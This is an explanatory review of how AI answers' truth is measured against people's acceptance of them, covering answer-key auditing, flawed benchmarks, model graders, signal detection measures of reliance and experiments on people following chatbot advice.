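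1. Experts label the claims and write a rationale for each label.
2. A model under test, the challenger, labels the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its own label and evidence.
3. An auditor, who can be an expert or another model, compares the two rationales and changes the label if the challenger's is stronger.
4. The challenger gets its score against the revised key.

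Suppose an expert marks "the drug cut deaths by 30%" as supported because a trial's abstract gives that figure. A challenger points to a results table that gives 13%. The auditor checks the table, sees that the challenger is right and changes the label.

The specialists audited three successively stronger challengers, and the accuracy of the labels on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The first challenger was right on about 73% of the hidden tests, so the labels from the first audit were more accurate than those of either the specialists or the challenger alone.

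An auditor is still a reader who decides which argument to accept. But if auditors had simply given in to arguments, they would have switched about as often for bad challenges as for good ones. In the first audit, specialists who had been wrong switched in 80% of the cases where the challenger was right, while specialists who had been right switched in only 17% of the cases where it was wrong. The researchers could calculate these rates because they had planted the errors themselves, so they knew those claims were false without a reader's verdict.

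A dispute arises only when the challenger disagrees with the key, so the method misses errors they share. On 11.2% of the hidden tests in the first audit, the specialist and the challenger were both wrong, and the error went uncorrected. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims again. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

The audits took less of the experts' effort than the original labelling, which took about two thirds of it. In a replay of the data, accuracy after three rounds was 76.2% instead of 90.9% when auditors saw only a quarter of the disputes. Requiring a second, AI auditor to approve each change made little difference (90.2%).

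Huang and colleagues warn that repeated revisions could fit an answer key to the way its challengers and auditors reason. They plan to bring experts back once revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels, and to hold audits only for challengers that beat the current key on the hidden tests. Without those tests, it would be hard to tell whether a key had improved or had only become more convincing to auditors.

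### What it means for a key to be wrong

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a correction on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, fixing 135 and removing 12, which left 338. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a consultancy, models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher. This suggests the old key had often marked correct answers wrong. The article puts GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different reports.

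Unit tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report and runs tests on the model's fix. Three software engineers reviewed each of its 500 problems before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems. That means at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed.

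In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. For example, the tests for one problem cover three bugs in a mathematics library, only one of which is described.

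The mathematicians accepted the old FrontierMath answers and the engineers approved the SWE-bench problems, but these keys were still wrong, which would be impossible if truth were agreement with the people who wrote the key. If a model gave the corrected answer to a FrontierMath problem in April, before the key changed, it is much more natural to say that the model was right and the key was wrong than to say that the model's answer was wrong in April and became right in June.

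A follower of Rorty can say that a better-informed audience replaced the earlier one. That is coherent, but the argument requires acceptance by a particular group of annotators to be enough to make an answer true, and it isn't enough if a better-informed audience can always overrule them. A follower of Rorty also has to explain what makes the new audience better informed. In the "get_annotation" case, the new audience had compared the test with the description and seen that the name was missing, which anyone can check.

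A model can also match an answer key from memory, without solving the problem, so matching the key is not the same as being correct. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some of the tasks.

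Replacing a faulty benchmark doesn't guarantee a better one. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. AI reviewers, with a human making the final decision, flagged 27.4%, and a separate group of engineers flagged 34.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks are broken ones that these models passed. This can happen because some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes.

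### When the grader is a model

Even with a perfect key, somebody has to decide whether an answer matches it, and people don't always agree. *PEDANTS* (2024) reports that pairs of annotators disagreed on 12.1% of 6,626 answers whose wording differed from the key's.

SimpleQA's grader is a language model, and Wei and colleagues disagreed with only two of the 300 grades they checked. But when it graded the third annotator's answers, 15 of the 56 it marked wrong were right. Both results can hold because the third annotator was rarely wrong, so a few grading mistakes made up a large share of the "wrong" marks. A grader with a low overall error rate can therefore exaggerate how often a very accurate model fails.

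Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared several automatic graders with four human annotators on 450 answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is how often two graders agree, and c is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human annotators' kappas with each other were 0.83 to 0.86. A language model prompted to act as a judge had kappas of 0.80 to 0.85 with the humans, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

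Older graders that count shared words did much worse, partly because they penalize long answers. One common score, F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. Suppose the key is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra". One of the reply's nine words is in the key and all of the key is in the reply, so F1 is 2 × (1/9 × 1)/(1/9 + 1) = 0.2. This correct answer fails at the pass mark of 0.5 that several studies used, while "Canberra" alone would score 1.

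This bias can also make a useless measure of confidence look good. If a researcher treats short answers as confident and the grader marks long answers wrong, confidence will seem to predict truth even if length is unrelated to truth. Santilli and colleagues found that counting an answer's characters did well as a measure of confidence under the word-matching graders but came last under the model judges, which showed almost no length bias.

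Model judges look less reliable on longer answers. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), took 100 correct answers and made four increasingly false versions of each. Six judge models gave lower scores as the errors increased, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.74 (−1 would be perfect), but a method that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one tracked the errors better.

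The test may be a little unfair to the judges, though. One question asks from whom the United States won its independence. The first three false versions change the date and other details but still say that British rule ended, and only the last says Spanish rule. A judge that gives the third version a good mark may be grading only whether it answers the question correctly.

Style is a bigger concern than length when separating truth from acceptance. If a judge gives higher scores for a confident tone, the truth score partly measures what persuades readers, even though no reader took part. Santilli and colleagues suggest wording and style as possible sources of bias in model judges, but they didn't test this. Style can have little effect on a judge that compares a name with a one-word key, but much more on an AI auditor that weighs two long rationales. Researchers could test for this by rewording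 an answer without changing its claims and seeing whether the score changes.

### Questions that are hard to write a key for

An answer key can become wrong when facts change. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by banning questions whose answers could change. Annotators could ask who Meredith's partner is in season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*, but not who her partner is without specifying a season. This keeps the key stable, but chatbot users usually want current information. Local facts are also harder to test with a single key. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) extended TruthfulQA to Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and found that models handled questions about universal knowledge better across languages than questions that depend on context or time.

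Vague questions are a different problem, because more research wouldn't settle them. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two annotators labelled answers without knowing which version of a model had written them. They agreed on 99.4% of answers about a capital city. For 240 narratives about bushfires, they always agreed on whether a narrative explicitly claimed that there had been arrests for arson, but agreed only 52.5% of the time on whether it was "responsive" (kappa 0.12). The researchers sensibly reported no result that depended on that label. A majority vote would have produced an answer key, but the key would have reflected little more than the choice of annotators.

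High agreement can also be misleading. When judging whether the narratives overstated somebody's legal status, the same annotators agreed on 90.8% of them, but the kappa was only 0.56. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 79% by chance, probably because one label was much more common than the other.

Contested questions come in several kinds. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, but he retired on a particular date, and a document could settle it. For scientific claims with mixed evidence, Huang and colleagues use a separate label, "inconclusive", which is itself a claim about the evidence and can be wrong. People can also be wrong about what a president did, but once they agree on that, an answer key to "Who was the greatest US president?" would mostly record their values. For questions of this kind, the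 argument that a truth score measures agreement is largely right.

SimpleQA deliberately excludes questions like that, along with any question its two annotators answered differently. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how truthful the model is on subjects where careful people disagree.

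## How acceptance is measured and set against accuracy

Researchers can use an answer key to check which answers are true, but to find out which ones people accept, they have to ask them or watch what they do. There is little agreement on how to do this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported how accurate people's final decisions were, 13 reported how often people followed wrong advice, and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI. Someone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

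### The instruments

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs", often on a scale from 1 to 7. Questionnaires are cheap and measure attitudes that may determine whether someone uses the system at all. But they don't refer to any particular answer, so someone who catches every error and someone who catches none can get the same score. They also predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18% (the correlation squared) of the variation in how often people followed the advice, and only 7% of the variation in how often they used the AI's explanations.

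A confidence rating applies to a single answer and can mean either how likely the answer is to be correct or how sure the rater is of their verdict. Someone who is certain that an answer is wrong should give 0% in the first sense and 100% in the second. People also use the scale differently. If one person says 90% whenever an answer looks fine and another says 70%, they may still believe the same thing.

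A judgement of correctness ("Do you think the AI's answer is correct?") is the easiest measure of acceptance to compare with an answer key, but it doesn't measure how sure people are or whether they would act on the answer. Being asked this after every item also makes people warier, because they realise that some answers are wrong. Chatbot users get no such reminder, so these experiments may understate how often people accept false answers in ordinary use.

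Switching is a behavioural measure. People answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and may then revise their own. The switch fraction is the share of decisions they change. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collected this first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that the method can't measure reliance when the first answer already matches the AI's. People also rarely write down an answer before they ask a chatbot, and writing one down might make them more reluctant to change it.

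*Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes a way to estimate acceptance without asking people for a first answer, by comparing people who see the advice with people who don't. Suppose the AI is right about a question that 40% of people get right without help. Advice could raise that share by at most 60 percentage points. If 70% of the people who see the advice get the question right, the increase is 30 points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 30/60, or 50%. The estimate doesn't show which individuals accepted the advice.

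For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it in full, and it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It does not depend on the true value. The person who valued a flat at 200,000, heard 300,000 and settled on 250,000 has a weight of 0.5. The advice improved that person's estimate if the flat is worth 290,000, but made it worse if the flat is worth 210,000.

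### Separate scores for correct and incorrect advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed scoring people separately on good and bad advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas, which in words are:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person ends up right.
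- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person stays right.

In the made-up example below, two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions before and after seeing the AI's answer. On 60 of the questions they agree with the AI from the start and don't change their minds.

| | Person C | Person D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts wrong, AI right (30 questions): switches on | 24 | 30 |
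| Starts right, AI wrong (10 questions): switches on | 6 | 0 |
| Switch fraction | 30% | 30% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24/30 = 80% | 30/30 = 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 4/10 = 40% | 10/10 = 100% |

Both people switch 30 times, but C gives up six correct answers and D gives up none.

The two scores can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that show similar examples with explanations that list the features behind the AI's prediction. Relative AI reliance was 0.3–32.9% higher with examples than with features alone, but relative self-reliance was 1.0–24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are too wide to establish how large the effects are, but they suggest that examples made people follow more of both the good and the bad advice. A single score could have hidden this,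 because the gain on good advice and the loss on bad advice partly cancel out.

Schemmer and colleagues' two scores leave out every case where the person and the AI agree at the start. An older method counts a case as over-reliance whenever the person's final answer matches a wrong answer from the AI, even if the person had made the same mistake unaided. Leaving those cases out is fair if the aim is to measure the AI's influence. But if someone already thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and a chatbot agrees, they have accepted a false answer and may now believe it more firmly, and neither of the two scores includes that case.

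The two scores also come from different questions. Relative self-reliance covers only questions that the person got right alone, where they probably know something about the subject. A high score doesn't show that they would catch an error on a subject they know nothing about, and many people use chatbots for such subjects.

### Discrimination and threshold

Let H be the share of true answers that a person accepts, and F the share of false answers they accept (the false acceptance rate). Both rise when the person becomes more willing to call any answer correct. Researchers use signal detection theory, from psychology, to separate this willingness from the ability to tell true answers from false ones. In this theory, each answer gives the reader some amount of evidence that it is true. The amounts for true answers form one bell curve, and those for false answers form another, usually centered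 lower. The reader accepts an answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models decide to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z(p) is the point on a bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) ≈ 1. Similarly, z(98%) ≈ 2 and z(16%) ≈ −1.

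*Discrimination*, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who accepts true and false answers equally often. The acceptance threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for someone who readily says "correct" and positive for someone who is reluctant to.

| Reader | H | F | d′ | c | Right verdicts if half the answers are true |
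| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Lenient | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 74% |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 | 74% |

These three readers are equally good at telling true answers from false ones and differ only in how much evidence they want before accepting an answer. The share of right verdicts in the last column depends on both their skill and their strictness, and also on how often the model's answers are true. If 95% of the answers were true, the lenient reader would be right 96% of the time and the strict reader 52%.

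The same formulas apply to the two users in the example near the start, who each accepted 88 of 100 answers. User A accepted 90% of true answers and 80% of false ones, so d′ is 0.44 and c is −1.06. User B accepted every true answer, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones, avoids infinite values by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. With that correction, user B has a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of about −1.1. The two users are about equally ready to say "correct", so they differ almost entirely in discrimination.

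People's overall performance can rise because they accept advice more or less readily, even if they get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. The paper therefore cautions against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

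If H and F both rise by x points and the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the share of right verdicts rises by x(2a − 1). For example, if the AI is right 75% of the time and a person accepts both right and wrong answers ten points more often, their accuracy rises by five points, even though they are no better at telling which answers are wrong.

### A test with exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested which explanations help people spot a wrong answer. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents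 for each correct verdict.

Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the *reasoning trace*, the long text that the model generates before its answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw an explanation that a second model wrote afterwards. For one group it gave reasons for the answer, and for the other it gave reasons both for and against.

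The table uses H and F values derived from the accuracy and recall (another name for H) that Palod and colleagues report. A few of these differ by about a point from the H and F values they report directly, but this changes no d′ by more than about 0.07.

| What people saw | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.1% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
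| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell the difference. The table supports only part of this. People who saw the trace became more willing to accept answers, as c fell from −0.18 to −0.42. But they accepted 15 points more of the correct answers and only 2 points more of the incorrect ones, so their discrimination also rose, to slightly above that of the two-sided group. The two groups were equally accurate, at 60.4%. Unlike the trace, the two-sided explanation improved discrimination without making people more willing to accept answers.

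Two of the paper's other claims don't fit its own figures. It says that only people who saw the two-sided explanation accepted more correct answers and rejected more incorrect ones than people who saw the answer alone, but people who saw the summary did both as well. Its introduction says that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust (the share of accepted answers that are false) compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, against 41.9% for the trace and 43.9% for the one-sided argument.

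The significance tests don't show which explanation is best, because each compares the two-sided explanation with another condition. People who saw the answer alone had 28% lower odds of a right verdict than the two-sided group (p = 0.032, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if the conditions were equal). Those who saw the trace did not differ significantly from the two-sided group (p = 0.933). No test compares the trace with the answer alone, so the claim that traces don't improve discrimination is untested.

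Even the tested advantage is uncertain. The raw difference in accuracy between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +17.0. The significant result comes from a regression that accounts for differences between people and between problems. People were more likely to accept a false answer after a one-sided argument than after a two-sided one (p = 0.017). But with four comparisons for each outcome, a strict correction for multiple testing would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither the accuracy result nor the acceptance result meets that threshold.

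With 25 people per condition, each value of H or F is based on about 100 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the margin of error on each d′ would be about ±0.4. The trace group's lead of 0.38 over the answer-alone group could then be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.9, and its lead of 0.04 over the two-sided group is too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment is too small to rank the explanations, but it suggests that all five groups were poor at spotting errors.

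It also shows that researchers can learn little from ratings of helpfulness. People found the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases and the trace in 56.5%, although the argument made them no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. Some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was correct, so these figures don't show that finding a trace helpful made anyone worse at judging.

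### False trust depends on the model

Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers wrong, because with a nearly perfect model false trust would be low for every kind of explanation. User A's figures showed the same effect. If *a* is the model's accuracy, then

false trust = F(1 − a) / (F(1 − a) + Ha)

The table applies this to the people who saw the reasoning trace, holding their H at 76.0% and F at 55.2% as the model improves.

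| Model's accuracy | False answers in 1,000 | False answers accepted | False trust | False acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500 | 276 | 42% | 55% |
| 80% | 200 | 110 | 15% | 55% |
| 95% | 50 | 28 | 4% | 55% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.7% | 55% |

False trust therefore can't be compared between studies unless their models were about equally accurate. It is useful for someone who wants to know how many of the answers they have accepted are wrong. The false acceptance rate is more useful for finding out how often people accept the model's wrong answers.

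The table is based on the assumption that people's standards stay the same as the model improves, but they would probably change, and often should. Someone who applied the trace group's standards to a model that is right 95% of the time would reject so many true answers that only 74% of their verdicts would be right. They would be right 95% of the time if they accepted every answer, but their false acceptance rate would be 100%, so a high rate isn't always a sign of gullibility.

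The best threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a false answer from this model were 19 times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the best threshold would be the midpoint, c = 0. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this reasoning to measure reliance. It compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. Unlike a false acceptance rate alone, its measure distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell the cases apart.

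### What models know and what readers think they know

A yes-or-no verdict on an answer depends on how confident a person must be to accept it. Confidence ratings can measure how well someone tells correct answers from incorrect ones without fixing that threshold. Steyvers and colleagues used them to compare readers with the models themselves in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. The study had 301 participants in its main experiments. It used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini for short-answer trivia questions.

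They obtained the two kinds of confidence as follows:

1. For a multiple-choice question, they read off the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and scaled them to add up to one. The model's confidence is the probability of the letter it chose.
2. For a trivia question, they let the model answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false. Its confidence is the probability it gave to "true".
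3. For the readers' confidence, they used the probabilities that people gave after seeing only the question and the explanation. Each person rated 40 answers.

They then scored both kinds of confidence in two ways. For the *expected calibration error*, they sorted answers into bins by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose someone gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confidence to another 50, of which half are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15. The second score, the AUC, here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

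| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

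With default explanations, readers scored worse than the models on both calibration and discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues call these differences the *calibration gap* and the *discrimination gap*. GPT-4o's calibration gap is small (0.024), so readers of its explanations were about as well calibrated as the model. But its discrimination gap is the largest of the three models (0.188), which means readers were much worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

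Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUC converts to d′ by the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC). This gives a d′ of 0.9 to 1.1 for the models' confidence and 0.3 to 0.4 for the readers' confidence. The readers' values fall within the range of 0.19 to 0.58 in the experiment with exam problems. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed, but both studies found people only slightly better than chance.

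The calibration figures depend heavily on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that every level of model confidence was about equally common, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 that people saw. A reader who put the chance of each answer being right at 80% would have looked overconfident in the experiment and slightly underconfident on the larger sample.

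The effects of length and certainty mentioned earlier come from a second set of experiments, in which the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind of about nine words gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. The longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them judge the answers. In the terms used above, length lowered the acceptance threshold without changing discrimination. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for those with no reasoning, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

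The "matched wording" rows in the table give the results when the certainty expressed in the explanation matched the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5's explanations used "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Matching closed 35% of the discrimination gap for PaLM 2, 51% for GPT-4o and 65% for GPT-3.5. The calibration gap shrank by about half for PaLM 2 and by about 70% for GPT-3.5, and readers of GPT-4o's explanations became better calibrated than the model.

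These gains probably overstate what a real system would achieve. Participants saw all the styles mixed together, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the style matched the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 instead of 0.694 and the calibration error was 0.203 instead of 0.150. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the gain in AUC is a little over half as large. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording gave similar results, so the effect is less likely to depend on one set of phrases.

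Matched wording did not help people choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people rated the model's answer and then chose an option. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful can help readers only if they know a better one, can look it up or can leave the question open.

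Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence won't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones if the model is equally confident in both. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions than a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence more clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What newer models change

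GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o are old models, and current ones are right more often. This improves some of the measures even if readers judge answers the same way. A reader who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right has a calibration error of 0.35 with a model that is right 55% of the time, and 0 with one that is right 90% of the time. Their AUC is 0.5 in both cases, because they rate true and false answers alike. A smaller calibration error or lower false trust with a newer model would therefore be weak evidence that readers had become better at telling true answers from false ones.

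Reasoning models also produce a trace before they answer, but according to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead. In their experiment, people who saw summaries had a d′ of 0.32, close to the figure for readers of the older models' explanations. This was 0.13 above the figure for the answer alone, a difference well within the margin of error. So there is little sign so far that the summaries most users see make errors easier to catch.

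Errors may become harder to catch as models improve, because the obvious ones may disappear first. The false acceptance rate could then rise while false trust falls. Testing this takes more effort with better models, since someone who reads 40 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time sees only about two false ones. To show people more false answers, researchers can choose questions that the model gets wrong, as Palod and colleagues did, or plant false answers.

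## Experiments that vary whether the answer is true

If people respond to the truth of an answer, they should accept fewer answers when a researcher replaces true ones with false ones. In experiments with chatbots, acceptance usually does fall, but often only slightly.

An early study used mistakes that a model made naturally. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims that other people had written to fool readers were true. One group had no help, another read Wikipedia passages, and another read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, of why the claim was true or false. The explanations were right about whether the claim was true in 78% of cases.

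| Correct verdicts | No help | Wikipedia passages | GPT-3.5's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims GPT-3.5 got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims GPT-3.5 got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Readers of the explanations were about as accurate as readers of Wikipedia and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they scored 35%, worse than people with no help. Every claim was either true or false, so they sided with the wrong explanation 65% of the time. Yet someone who sided with every explanation would have scored 78% overall, slightly more than the 74% these readers scored using their own judgement.

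People without help also did worse on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so those claims were probably harder. To rule out difficulty as an explanation, a researcher has to decide at random whether the AI answers a given question correctly.

### A chatbot that is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each participant answered seven such puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, GPT-4o, give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

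Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 worked alone and 238 could ask the chatbot about any puzzle, which they did a little over half the time. Of the puzzles on which they consulted it, they followed its answer on 92.7% when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. That is a d′ of about 0.6, which means they were only slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of puzzles when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both figures include puzzles on which they never asked it. They were also more confident in their answers overall than people working alone (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall measurably as the chatbot was wrong on more puzzles.

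Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong submitted its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But this count doesn't measure how hard people thought. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, so someone who had already settled on 10 cents before asking would also be counted. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the chatbot's influence, because it accounts for the mistakes people make anyway.

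The other two experiments changed the conditions in which people worked. In one, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
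| 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| No bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Time pressure made people worse at solving puzzles without the chatbot (accuracy on a single puzzle was 46.9% with no time limit and 32.6% with one), but it did not make them ask the chatbot more often. The table suggests that time pressure also removed people's already limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure scored 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

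Bonuses and feedback had a clearer effect. People rejected wrong answers twice as often and followed right answers slightly more, so d′ rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2. Wrong answers still lowered accuracy in this group, which solved 64.2% of the puzzles they did without the chatbot but only 45.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave tested bonuses and feedback only together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

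### When following is the sensible policy

The main objection to calling the participants gullible is that people should follow an adviser who is right more often than they are. Modern chatbots solve puzzles like these easily, so a participant who had used one before had good reason to trust the one in the experiment. Nobody told the participants that it would be wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept part of this objection, saying that surrender is not inherently irrational and can even be the best choice.

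Their own figures show how strong the objection is. If a chatbot is right in a share *a* of cases and people keep using it as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy is

71.0% × a + 31.5% × (1 − a)

When *a* is about 0.36, this equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone. A chatbot that is right more than 36% of the time therefore improves people's accuracy, even though they follow most of its mistakes. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so people with access to it averaged about 51%. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, they would average 69%. The results from Si and colleagues give nearly the same break-even point, 35%.

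If each mistake the chatbot caused did ten times as much harm as one it prevented, it would have had to be right about 85% of the time to prevent as much harm as it caused. The ratio could be that high for advice about drug doses, where a person who is unsure might otherwise have asked a pharmacist.

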